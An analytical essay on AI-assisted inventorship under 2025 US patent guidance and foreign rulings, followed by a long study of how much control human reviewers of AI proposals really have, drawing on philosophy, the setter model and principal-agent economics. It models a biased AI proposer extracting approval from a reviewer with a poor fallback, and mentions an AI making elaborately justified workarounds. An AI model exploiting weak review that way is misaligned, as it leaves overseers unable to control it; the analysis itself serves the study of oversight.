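On 28 November 2025, under a new director, the office withdrew the 2024 guidance entirely. Its replacement, USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), is about two pages long and makes three main changes:

- AI systems are tools, like laboratory equipment, software or research databases. They may "provide services and generate ideas", but they remain tools of the human who conceived the invention.
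- When one person works with an AI system, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention under the traditional test, the one from the AZT case.
- The *Pannu* factors apply only between humans. An AI system cannot be a joint inventor, so when there is only one human there is no joint inventorship to analyse.

The transaxle and cancer examples now sit in an archive on USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* page, which describes the archived material as not current.

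The office supported its view that tools may supply ideas by citing older decisions that allow inventors to use "the services, ideas, and aid of others". One is the Supreme Court's 1853 decision about Samuel Morse's telegraph, in which the judges held that it made no difference whether an inventor got information from books or from talking to scientists. These decisions protect an inventor who had help, but they assume that there is an inventor, so they don't settle cases where the help consists of the whole invention.

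Many lawyers read the 2025 guidance as more lenient than the 2024 guidance, and its tone is more lenient. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, compare it to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where the rules stay the same but referees enforce them differently. But its wording may be stricter for someone working alone. Under the 2024 guidance, that person had to contribute significantly to each claim, and the AI system could supply the rest. The 2025 guidance requires the person to have had in mind every element of the claimed invention, clearly enough that someone of ordinary skill could build it.

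Suppose Morgan had done all the work in the third scenario alone. The horizontal split came from the AI, Puerto5. If Morgan may adopt that idea as he would one from a textbook, he still conceived the whole design. But then it is unclear why he could not adopt two of the AI's ideas, or all of them.

### Understanding a design only after reading it

The hardest case is a person who adopts all of them. Before Ruth reads Puerto5's first design, she has only a goal. Afterwards she knows every part of the design, can describe it precisely, and could hand it to a mechanic to build. Her idea is now definite, permanent and complete. The remaining dispute is whether an idea she took in by reading *formed* in her mind, as the test requires.

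Some lawyers think that a person who checks or chooses AI output might qualify as an inventor under the US patent office's 2025 guidance. In *USPTO Issues Revised 2025 Inventorship Guidance For AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the office ties conception to the inventor's ability to describe the invention in detail. The firm suggests that a person who describes an AI's output well enough could then be named as the inventor, even without having thought of its critical parts, and calls this the most significant issue the guidance leaves open. Another firm, Foley Hoag, is more confident. According to its *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance On Inventorship For AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), a scientist who reviews a set of AI-generated solutions, notices that one is unexpectedly useful and pursues it may now qualify, despite having originated none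 of them.

Others read the same two pages strictly. Rich and Borella expect challengers in court to ask whether the human had a definite idea or only a research plan that the AI system completed. An inventor may have to show that they conceived every element of the claim. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, also read the guidance as a return to human conception alone.

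Courts seem more likely to adopt the strict reading. If a human colleague had handed Ruth the finished design, nobody would call her its inventor, although she would understand it just as well. The office says the same standard applies whether or not anyone used AI. It also repeats, for plants, the rule from the white oak case that appreciating something without helping to create it is not enough. Foley Hoag's reading has less support in the text. The firm says the new test requires a "significant contribution" to conception, but the office now uses that kind of language only for joint inventors, and it never says that selecting an output is enough.

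One good argument for the generous reading is that, under the strict reading, a useful invention gets no patent if an AI system supplied the design, because it has no inventor. If a colleague had supplied the design, the colleague could be credited instead. In 2024 the patent office openly accepted that AI-supplied designs would go unpatented, reasoning that patents exist to encourage human ingenuity. The 2025 guidance does not discuss that result.

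An applicant might never notice the difference, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. A dispute is more likely to arise years later, when the owner sues for infringement and the defendant tries to invalidate the patent. The office's guidance does not bind the courts, and judges had not ruled on its approach by mid-November 2026, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody.

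A recent case about human inventors has made it riskier to list the wrong inventors on a patent. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, decided on 2 April 2026, a company had designed railing panels with help from two employees of a Chinese firm, but its patents left out one of the people who had conceived the design. The Federal Circuit held that a patent is invalid if it lists the wrong inventors and the owner cannot legally correct the list, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2026). Judge Lourie, who had dissented on the sixth AZT patent, wrote the opinion.

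A patent that omits a human inventor can sometimes be corrected by adding that person. But if an AI system conceived the entire invention, Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* points out, there appears to be nobody to add and no way to save the patent. Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor could act as a "poison pill" for the whole patent, including claims that people did conceive. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that buyers and investors should treat doubt about who invented something as a separate risk and account for it in the price.

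Lawyers advise inventors to keep records. Rich and Borella recommend sketching or writing down the invention before turning to an AI tool, then keeping the prompts, the responses and a note of every later change. A sketch made before the first prompt would help show that the person had the idea first, as Burroughs Wellcome's draft of 6 February 1985 did. Nixon Peabody adds that specific prompts are better evidence than general ones. In the firm's example, someone who only asked an AI for possible treatments in a mass of cancer data would need to show creative screening or testing afterwards. This suggests the firm thinks people who do substantial work on an output have some chance of counting as inventors, but people who only approve it do not.

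### Rai's proposal to reward careful testing

In *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, the Duke law professor Arti Rai proposes making reliability central to inventorship. People could be inventors if they built and tested a specialised AI system that produces credible results, or if they refined a system's results. People who only typed a generic question would not qualify, and neither would the developers of a general-purpose model.

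Her main reason is that AI systems can produce half-formed ideas with very little effort. US patent law requires little evidence that an idea works, as the AZT case showed, so speculators could race to patent large numbers of untested ideas. Careful researchers would then have to pay for licences or might be unable to patent their own results. Even an unpatented guess, once published, can count as earlier knowledge and block a later patent. Rewarding people who test ideas would encourage testing, which is now scarce, and would keep a role for humans that is more than a formality.

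Rai also thinks the current rules encourage people to hide their use of AI. She examined 135 patents on molecules, treatments and similar outputs held by drug companies that rely heavily on AI, and only four mentioned using it. In related work with Janet Freilich, she found that these companies' patents on small-molecule drugs discussed testing in living animals significantly less than patents from companies using conventional methods. The sample is small, and Rai identified the companies partly from their own marketing, so some may use AI less than they advertise. But if so few patents disclose the use of AI, examiners can hardly judge whether applicants used it well.

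Rai would therefore have examiners state that applicants had named the right inventors if the applicants disclosed how they had used AI and showed enough human involvement. Courts could treat the statement as a safe harbour against later challenges. She thinks a short disclosure would be enough, such as the roughly two pages of a journal article in which the company Insilico Medicine described how it had used AI to find a target for a lung disease and design a molecule to act on it.

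The most serious objection Rai reports is that a start-up may need a patent to raise money for the tests she wants to see. Research suggests that patents help young companies raise money, and that the first patent matters most. Rai answers that sound, well-described AI methods could replace some of the expensive testing, especially if public bodies such as the FDA provide trusted models for predicting whether a drug is toxic. This would help only if the models were good enough to replace those tests.

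A rule that rewards testing is also hard to reconcile with the AZT case, where exceptionally skilled testers got no credit. Rai could reply that Broder and Mitsuya were testing other people's idea, whereas someone who tests an AI's idea displaces no human inventor. That distinction is fair, but it makes inventorship depend on whether the idea came from a person or a machine, and the office now says that there is no separate standard for AI. Rai accepts that Congress or the courts would have to make the change. She wrote while the 2024 guidance was in force and thought it generally sound, so her proposal now has a weaker basis.

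### Courts outside the United States

Patent law commonly requires an inventor to be human. Singh, Sareen and Joshi find this rule in the US, the EU and India in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*. Courts differ more over how to treat the person behind the AI system, a question several have had a chance to consider in Thaler's DABUS applications.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2024 that DABUS could not be an inventor but that Thaler could name himself as the inventor, even though he added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The judges held that a person can be the inventor despite heavy use of AI, but did not specify how much the person must contribute. They reasoned that no known system searches for inventions without any human preparation or influence.

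The Swiss Federal Administrative Court reached a similar result in June 2025, but came closer to crediting people for recognising an invention. It allowed Thaler to be registered as the inventor because he had taken part in the AI's process, recognised the result as an invention and applied for the patent. On that reasoning, Ruth would have a much better case in Switzerland than in the US.

Both judgments are about whom an applicant may name as the inventor on a form. The German patent office does not check whether that person really is the inventor, so a rival could still dispute this later. The judgments are more generous than the American guidance, but they do not establish that approving an AI's output is enough to own a valid patent.

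The UK Supreme Court did not decide whether a person who uses an AI as a tool can be the inventor of what it produces. When it rejected Thaler's patent applications in December 2023, it noted that he had not claimed to be the inventor and to have used his AI system, DABUS, as a tool.

### Copyright and control

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, such as the particular words of a story or lines of a drawing, but not the idea, so a person has to contribute some of the expression to claim copyright. The second part of the US Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, treats whether a person is the author of AI output largely as a question of control.

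The US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control to make them authors of the output. A prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines how they are expressed. In one of the office's examples, a user asked for a picture of a cat in a robe, wearing glasses, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system followed some of the instructions but not others, and added details the prompt didn't specify, including a stray human hand.

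Many people told the Copyright Office that a user who keeps revising a prompt until the picture is right should count as its author. The office compared revising a prompt to rolling dice again, because more attempts give the user more outputs to choose from without giving them more control over how the system makes each one. Others argued that a user becomes the author by adopting an output as their own, much as Jackson Pollock accepted where his paint happened to fall. The office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his own body. It did not accept that choosing one image from a set the user did not control is an act of authorship.

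A person who creatively selects and arranges several AI-generated images, for example in a comic book, can hold copyright in the arrangement but not in the individual images. A person can also hold copyright in their changes to an output, or in the parts of their own drawing that remain visible after an AI system reworks it. The US Copyright Office said that future systems might give users enough control through prompts alone to claim copyright in the output.

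Patent and copyright law can therefore treat the same person in opposite ways. Suppose an engineer thinks of every part of a new transaxle and asks an AI system to draw it. Under patent law, the engineer conceived the invention, and it doesn't matter that a machine made the drawing. But if the AI system determined how the drawing looks, the engineer may not be its author under copyright law.

Jason Allen's lawsuit, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, tests the Copyright Office's view of prompts. Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He said he entered at least 624 prompts. The office refused to register the picture in 2023 because he would not exclude the parts Midjourney generated, and he sued in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024. Allen argues that he had a picture in mind and kept directing the system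 until the output matched it. In the office's view, Midjourney determined which images he could choose from, even though rejecting many of them helped him find the one he wanted.

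## How much a power to refuse controls

In cases like Allen's, courts and officials must decide who deserves credit for a result. A reviewer faces the more practical question of how far the power to say no can bring about a good result.

### Where the patent comparison holds and where it fails

A tester does not determine what the solution is, and in this one respect the comparison with patent law holds. The NIH scientists could have found that AZT failed, and Burroughs Wellcome might then have dropped it, but their tests could not have turned it into a different drug. Similarly, a reviewer who may only accept or refuse an AI's proposal cannot change it. Suppose one physician would have preferred a gentler acne cream than the AI chose, and another a stronger one. If both find the AI's choice acceptable and approve it, the patient gets the same cream from either, even though the physicians'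 preferences differ.

The comparison fails because someone can get credit for an invention without knowing whether it works, which is what a reviewer most needs to know. Moffett got credit for his list of 69 possible antiperspirants, but anyone who wanted an effective one depended on the people who tested them.

Inventorship also doesn't depend on who designed the test. Sterne Kessler's *When AI drives discovery* (2026) describes a hypothetical company whose AI platform generates the structure of a new peptide drug, identifies its use, picks the disease to target, and specifies the laboratory tests that will confirm its strength and safety. The research team runs those tests and confirms what the AI predicted. This team's position under patent law is much the same as that of the NIH scientists, since neither group conceived the drug, but the two groups differ greatly as reviewers. The NIH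 scientists had their own test on live virus, which the company in their case could not run. The team in the example checked the AI's answer against a criterion the AI had chosen, and the AI could easily have overlooked the same problem in designing both the drug and the tests.

Patent law therefore helps identify where a proposal came from, but it can't settle whether refusing proposals amounts to control. Philosophers and economists have studied that question more directly, mostly without AI in mind.

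### Control by standing ready to step in

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can control something without doing anything to it. Someone has *virtual control* over a process if they let it run while it goes as they want but would step in if it strayed. One of Pettit's examples is a rider who lets a horse choose its own way but keeps hold of the reins. In a lecture on democracy, Pettit (2024) drew a similar distinction for citizens, who can control a government's conduct "on an active or standby basis".

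Pettit also used the idea to explain social regularities, as Hindriks describes in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (2021). On Pettit's theory, rules explain why people keep behaving in a certain way, while self-interest explains why the behaviour would survive a disturbance. Hindriks doubts that the evidence supports such a neat division, but the division helps in thinking about review. If an AI system's proposals are consistently good, the main reason is probably how its developers built it. The reviewer may still be what would keep patients or customers safe if the proposals got worse.

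On this account, a reviewer who never refuses could have a great deal of control or none, depending on what they would do with a bad proposal. An unbroken run of approvals is often weak evidence about that. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faulty proposals and never refuses a sound one. If 0.1% of proposals are faulty, this reviewer has about an 85% chance of approving 200 in a row. If 2% are faulty, the chance drops to about 4%, and a run of 200 approvals should make a manager suspect that the reviewer isn't looking. A manager who doesn't know how common faults are could slip in some proposals with known faults and see whether the reviewer catches them.

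A thought experiment in Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) gives the person standing by much more power. A man called Black wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will force him to do it only if Jones is going to choose something else, perhaps with a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never acts.

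Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though Jones could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt was attacking the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, not proposing a theory of oversight. But in his example, Black guarantees the outcome while Jones is responsible for it, so a person can guarantee an outcome without being responsible for it.

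A reviewer who never refuses might be like Frankfurt's Black when he doesn't need to intervene. But Black has two abilities that few reviewers have. First, he is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Black could tell from Jones's face, which might always twitch before one choice and never before the other. Second, Black can make Jones do the specific thing he wants. A reviewer can usually stop an AI's proposal but can't put a better one in its place. If Black could only block actions, Jones might end up doing nothing, which isn't what Black wanted.

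### Control as responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer, a philosopher who has defended Frankfurt's conclusion for decades, suggested in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that responsibility need not require control. He later developed a different way of putting it with Mark Ravizza, in which responsibility requires one kind of control but not another. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the two kinds with a pair of cars:

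- In the first case, he steers a working car to the right and could have steered it to the left. He has *guidance control*, because he actually guides the car, and *regulative control*, because he had the power to guide it differently.
- In the second case, he again steers to the right, and the car responds normally. Unknown to him, the steering is broken in such a way that the car would have gone right whatever he did. He has guidance control without regulative control.

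Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility. Guidance control has two conditions. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a suitable range of situations the same process would lead the person to recognise a good reason to act differently and to act on it. The process must also be the person's own, and not the result of something like secret brain stimulation.

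In review, suppose a physician studies a prescription carefully and approves it for good reasons. She doesn't know that her "refuse" button does nothing and that the prescription would have gone out anyway. Like the driver of the second car, she guided her own approval and is responsible for it, but she had no power over what the patient received. Suppose another physician has a working button but approves everything by reflex. He could have stopped the prescription, but no reason against it would have led him to do so. He fails Fischer's test even if every prescription so far has been good.

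Fischer's test is stricter than it looks because it holds the actual process fixed. A reviewer who skims might truthfully say that she would have noticed a dangerous dose if she had read closely, but she passes the test only if skimming would have led her to refuse it. Pettit's standard is arguably easier to meet, since she could have virtual control if something would alert her and make her read closely.

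In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted guidance control to machines, starting with autonomous weapons. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for control. The person may be unable to influence the most important parts of the process, may lack information, or may only be pushing a button when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead propose two necessary conditions for control.

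The first is *tracking*, which requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Their example is an image classifier that correctly labelled photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have mislabelled a husky in the snow.

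For a reviewer, tracking means that they would refuse a proposal if it were bad and accept it if it were good. Someone who approves everything meets only the second condition. Someone who approves whatever comes with a confident explanation is in a position like the classifier's, because the results are good as long as the proposals explained confidently are also the good ones.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely when they crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. They extend this to pilots who rely on collision-avoidance systems. A pilot should check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot could have checked but didn't, responsibility for an accident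 may trace back to that failure. If the system's designers made this check impossible, responsibility may trace back to them instead.

A reviewer who never refuses and could not have spotted a fault might still be responsible for taking on the job without asking whether anyone could do it. That seems right as an account of blame, but responsibility for that earlier decision doesn't protect the patient from a bad prescription now.

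Tracking may also fail as a test of the reviewer's control, because the reasons that the system tracks can belong to its designers, to legislators or to other people in the chain. If an AI system faithfully followed its developer's reasons, and the developer's aims differed from the reviewer's, the system could meet the tracking condition while the reviewer controlled very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept something close to this, saying that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. Their account addresses the worry that no human is in control, but a reviewer may also want to know whether the human in control is the reviewer.

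### What a veto is worth against a determined proposer

Fischer's and Frankfurt's examples leave out what happens to someone who says no and has to live with the fallback. Economists have studied this in detail. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a town where officials propose a budget and voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, the law sets spending at a fallback level, such as zero or last year's amount. The officials want to spend as much as possible and know what the voters want.

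The model is easiest to follow with one reviewer and a single scale. Suppose the reviewer wants 0 and likes a result less the further it is from 0 in either direction. The proposer wants 10. If the reviewer refuses, the result is −4.

The reviewer will accept anything from −4 to 4, since all of it is at least as good as the fallback, so the proposer offers 4. The reviewer accepts and ends up four steps from what they wanted, exactly as far as if they had refused. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that people approve when they are indifferent. Otherwise the proposer would offer slightly less than 4.) If the fallback is −8, the reviewer will accept anything up to 8, and the proposer offers 8.

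The reviewer does no better than by refusing, but the veto still helps, because without it the proposer would choose 10. The last column of this table shows how many steps closer the veto brings the result to what the reviewer wants.

| Fallback | Reviewer accepts | Proposer offers | Value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only 0 | 0 | 10 |
| −1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 9 |
| −4 | −4 to 4 | 4 | 6 |
| −8 | −8 to 8 | 8 | 2 |
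| −12 | −12 to 12 | 10 | 0 |

The worse the fallback, the less control the reviewer gets from being able to refuse. In the first row the reviewer gets exactly what they want, and in the last row the proposer does. The approval rate doesn't show this difference, because the reviewer approves in every row.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if officials can impose some taxes without their approval, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". When every tax needs approval, refusing means no spending at all, and officials can use the threat of closed schools to pass a very large budget. If the law guarantees a moderate budget, the threat is weaker. In the table, this is like moving the fallback from −4 to −1, which reduces the offer from 4 to 1.

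A later change to Oregon's school budget rules made it possible to test the model. When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, a district's fallback budget depended on a base amount related to its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. For many districts, this was little or nothing. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The evidence covers only one state and one kind of decision, but it fits the model's main prediction.

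This suggests that people who review AI proposals would have more control if they had better alternatives to approval, even if they got no better at checking. A physician who can send a patient to a dermatologist within a week can reasonably refuse a mediocre prescription. If the alternative is months without treatment, the same physician may reasonably approve it.

A power to amend changes the result more than a better fallback does. A reviewer who can rewrite the proposal freely changes it to 0, whatever the proposer wanted. But a small power to amend may achieve nothing. Suppose the reviewer has time to move any proposal by at most two steps. A proposer who knows this offers 6, the reviewer moves it to 4, and the result is the same as before. The power to send a proposal back helps if the reviewer can hold out for something better, but a proposer who expects the reviewer to give in eventually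 can offer 4 every time.

Asking a rival for a proposal also helps, though how much depends on what the rival is after:

- If the rival wants −10, the two proposers keep undercutting each other. An offer of 4 loses to −3, which loses to 2, and so on until one of them offers 0.
- If the rival wants 3, it offers 3. The first proposer has no reason to go lower, since that would move the result even further from 10. The reviewer gains one step.
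- If the rival also wants 10 and cares only about the result, it has no reason to undercut an offer of 4, and nothing changes.
- If each proposer cares mainly about being chosen, they compete their way down to 0 even if both would privately prefer 10.

A second copy of the same AI system with the same instructions may therefore add little competition. It could still catch accidental mistakes, which this model leaves out.

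The model applies to an AI system, whether or not it has desires, whenever training or instructions push its proposals in a direction the reviewer doesn't want and it takes account of what the reviewer will accept. Romer and Rosenthal did not assume bad intentions either, and thought a school superintendent might sincerely believe that the community needed more schooling. But if an AI system aims at what the reviewer wants, it offers 0, and if it ignores the reviewer's limits, its offers could fall anywhere. The figures in the table are for a well-informed proposer with a consistent bias, which is a pessimistic assumption about most current AI proposals.

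The model is too optimistic in assuming that everyone knows exactly what each proposal will do, which means the reviewer never accepts anything worse than the fallback. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Lupia (1992) relaxed one of the restrictions by studying voters who know the status quo better than the new proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants. Reviewers of AI proposals are often in that position. If a proposal looks like 4 but is really 7, a reviewer with a fallback of −4 will approve it and end up worse off than if they had refused.

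### Formal and real authority

A reviewer can learn more before deciding, but that takes time. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this tradeoff. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A boss can have formal authority while a subordinate has real authority.

In the model, a subordinate looks for a project and recommends one to the boss. Each may or may not find out what the available projects would bring. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If she doesn't, it is sensible for her to approve whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because a project chosen blindly could be much worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping.

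Four quantities determine how much the right to decide is worth:

- *B* is the value to the boss of her favourite project.
- *E* is the chance that the boss is informed.
- *e* is the chance that the subordinate is informed.
- *α* is the share of *B* that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. It measures how well their interests match.

Leaving aside the effort of looking, the boss can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. The first term covers the cases where she knows enough to choose, and the second covers the cases where she relies on the subordinate.

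Suppose *B* is 100, the boss is informed 10% of the time, the subordinate is informed 90% of the time, and *α* is 0.7. The boss can expect 66.7, with 10 from projects she picks and 56.7 from projects the subordinate picks. The subordinate picks 89% of the projects that go ahead. If the boss gave up the right to decide, and both kept looking as hard as before, she could expect 64, so her formal authority is worth only 2.7.

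In general, the right to decide is worth *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*. It matters only when both sides are informed and disagree, since otherwise the same project goes ahead whoever has the right. Doubling the boss's chance of being informed doubles the value of her authority, which is worth nothing if she is never informed. If a company gives one reviewer ten times as many AI proposals to approve, the reviewer may keep the same formal authority but lose most of its value.

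Even these figures overstate the control of a reviewer who can only refuse, because the boss in the model can also replace the subordinate's project with her own favourite. Aghion and Tirole assume that each side's favourite project is good for the other side, or at least does it no harm, and that refusing everything brings nothing. Under these assumptions, a boss who could only refuse would never gain by refusing, however much she knew.

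A veto becomes useful again if some of the projects the subordinate might recommend would harm the boss. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of three plausible projects is harmful and the subordinate can prove which one it is. An uninformed boss can announce that she will approve nothing until she sees evidence that rules out the harmful project. She still doesn't know which of the other two is better, but she has obtained information by using her right to refuse. A reviewer could do the same by refusing any AI-written code that arrives without test results the reviewer can reproduce. This works only if the evidence is easy to verify. If the AI merely asserts that its proposal is safe, the reviewer is no better informed.

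In the model, reviewers also have a reason to look less as AI systems improve. The boss gains (1 − *αe*)*B* from being informed, which is 37 in the example above. If the subordinate becomes informed 99% of the time and *α* rises to 0.95, the gain falls to about 6. If the effort of looking outweighs that gain, the boss should stop looking. The essay *Rubber stamp errors* goes further and defends rubber-stamping as a sign of a healthy organisation, arguing that if a boss often has to refuse, nobody trusts anyone else enough to delegate real work.

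That is reasonable where people have earned each other's trust. But *α* is an estimate, and a reviewer who stops checking the AI system's proposals also stops learning whether they still match what the reviewer wants. The reviewer could go on trusting an *α* of 0.95 long after the real figure had dropped. Occasional close checks would be worth more than the formula suggests, because they also keep the estimate up to date.

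Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate goes ahead without permission and the boss can reverse the decision later at some cost. If reversing costs 30, the boss will let a mistake that costs 10 stand and undo one that costs 100. In the later stages of the Utah pilot, physicians similarly review prescriptions after patients receive them. The arrangement works well for decisions that people can undo, but a physician who stops a treatment can't always undo its side effects.

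Another part of their argument applies less clearly to AI. They warn that a boss who interferes too much discourages subordinates from looking for good projects, since the boss may overrule whatever they find. An AI system doesn't obviously put in less effort because a person might reject its work.

### How much information a verdict carries

Another way to measure a reviewer's influence is to count the information in their decisions, in bits. A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing among eight options conveys at most 3 bits, because three such answers can pick out one of eight. The tests that found the best of Moffett's 69 antiperspirants supplied at most 6.1 bits.

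A yes-or-no verdict conveys at most 1 bit, and less if people can predict it. If a reviewer approves a share *p* of proposals, the average information per verdict is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A reviewer who approves 95% of the time conveys, on average, about 0.29 bits of information per verdict. At 99% the figure is about 0.08 bits, and for someone who always approves it is zero. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so an AI-written plan of 2,000 letters might contain 2,000 bits. By this measure, a reviewer who approves 95% of such plans would need around 7,000 verdicts to convey as much information as one plan contains.

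The figure of 0.29 bits is an upper limit on how much a verdict can reveal about the proposal. Refusing 5% of proposals at random also produces 0.29 bits per verdict, but none of that information is about quality. Suppose instead that 5% of proposals are bad, and a reviewer refuses 80% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. That reviewer also approves about 95% of proposals, and each verdict provides about 0.17 bits of information about whether the proposal was good.

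A few bits can still matter a great deal, partly because the number of bits doesn't measure what is at stake. Someone who stops a fatal prescription conveys very little information but saves a life. Rare decisions also convey more information than common ones. If a reviewer approves 95% of the time, each approval conveys only 0.07 bits, while each refusal conveys 4.3.

Bits also add up quickly when each answer shapes the next question. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from more than a million. A reviewer who repeatedly chooses the better of two versions of a design could get close to what they want, as long as the new versions differ in ways the reviewer cares about and the possibilities include something near their ideal.

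Verdicts can influence proposals that the reviewer never sees. *Human in counterfactual loop* discusses systems that act on predictions of what a human overseer would decide. A weak system might have to consult the overseer regularly to predict well, but many similar systems could share the answers, so each would take little of the overseer's time. One refusal could then change thousands of later actions. The essay also warns that this removes only some of the worries about automation. One problem is that a mistaken verdict, or a mistaken prediction of one, would spread just as widely.

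Reviewers can convey far more by explaining a refusal than by only refusing. For example, Sumner's rule against elaborately justified workarounds affected a large amount of Bun's new code that he never read. Claude would have learned from a bare refusal that something was wrong, but not what it was.

The number of bits a reviewer's choice conveys matters less than the options they choose between. In the earlier example, a reviewer who wants 0 gains nothing by choosing between an offer of 4 and a fallback of −4. If a rival has offered 0, the reviewer still chooses between two options and conveys at most 1 bit, but gets exactly what they want.

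## When checking a proposal is easier than producing it

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss's right to decide gives her more real control when she is informed more often. People who review AI proposals inform themselves by checking, so their control depends on how much work checking takes. Optimists about human review think it usually takes far less work than producing the proposal. Their intuition often comes from computer science, where it has a precise form for one class of problems.

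### Factoring and the class NP

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. One way to find them is to divide 8,633 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first prime that divides it evenly is the 24th, 89, and the other factor is 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication.

The gap between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. If a 600-digit number has two 300-digit factors, trying every possible divisor could take around 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Checking the two factors by long multiplication takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications. Faster ways of factoring exist, but no publicly known method would finish in a reasonable time on ordinary computers.

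NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. One example is "Does the number *N* have a factor between 2 and *k*?" If *N* is 8,633 and *k* is 90, the evidence is the factor 89. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without such evidence.

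Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker who can answer the question alone can ignore the evidence. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists think they are not, but nobody has proved it. A checker can always produce answers too, by testing one candidate after another. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains, the gap between producing and checking is therefore the computation the search takes, and P versus NP is the question of whether there is always a way to avoid the search.

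A proof that P equals NP would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method of solution, though a method that is "quick" in the technical sense can still be too slow to use. A proof that they differ would establish that checking is easier than solving for some problems, but not that factoring is one of them. It would also concern the hardest cases of a problem as the cases get larger, so it would reveal little about the typical proposal a reviewer has to check.

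Problems in NP are also guaranteed to have short evidence only when the answer is "yes". Suppose a program has 100 on-off settings, and the question is whether any combination makes it crash. A single bad combination proves the answer is yes, but proving the answer is no may require ruling out about 10³⁰ combinations. Reviewers often need a "no" of this kind, for example when they ask whether a plan contains anything harmful.

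### Programs that stop

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people infer too much from NP when they claim that verification is easier than generation. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The claim is therefore limited to "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

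His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program can just print "hello" and stop. But no single procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it halts. If someone had such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program.

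Reviewers, however, only have to judge the program in front of them, not every possible program, and they can refuse it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, made this reply in the comments. If he asked for a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he would say "try again". He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. If he got a pile of 6.0000001 inches, which is hard to judge, he could easily ask for a taller one.

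The difficulty of checking a proposal depends partly on what the proposer supplies with it, so a reviewer can also ask for evidence. Another commenter suggested a different counterexample, semiprimes, which are numbers with exactly two prime factors. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes, but checking that a large number is a semiprime seems to require factoring it. The check becomes easy if the person who made the number also provides the primes.

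A reviewer who refuses every proposal they can't check loses the good ones along with the bad, and gets the fallback instead. This policy works well only if the proposals they can check are about as useful as the ones they can't.

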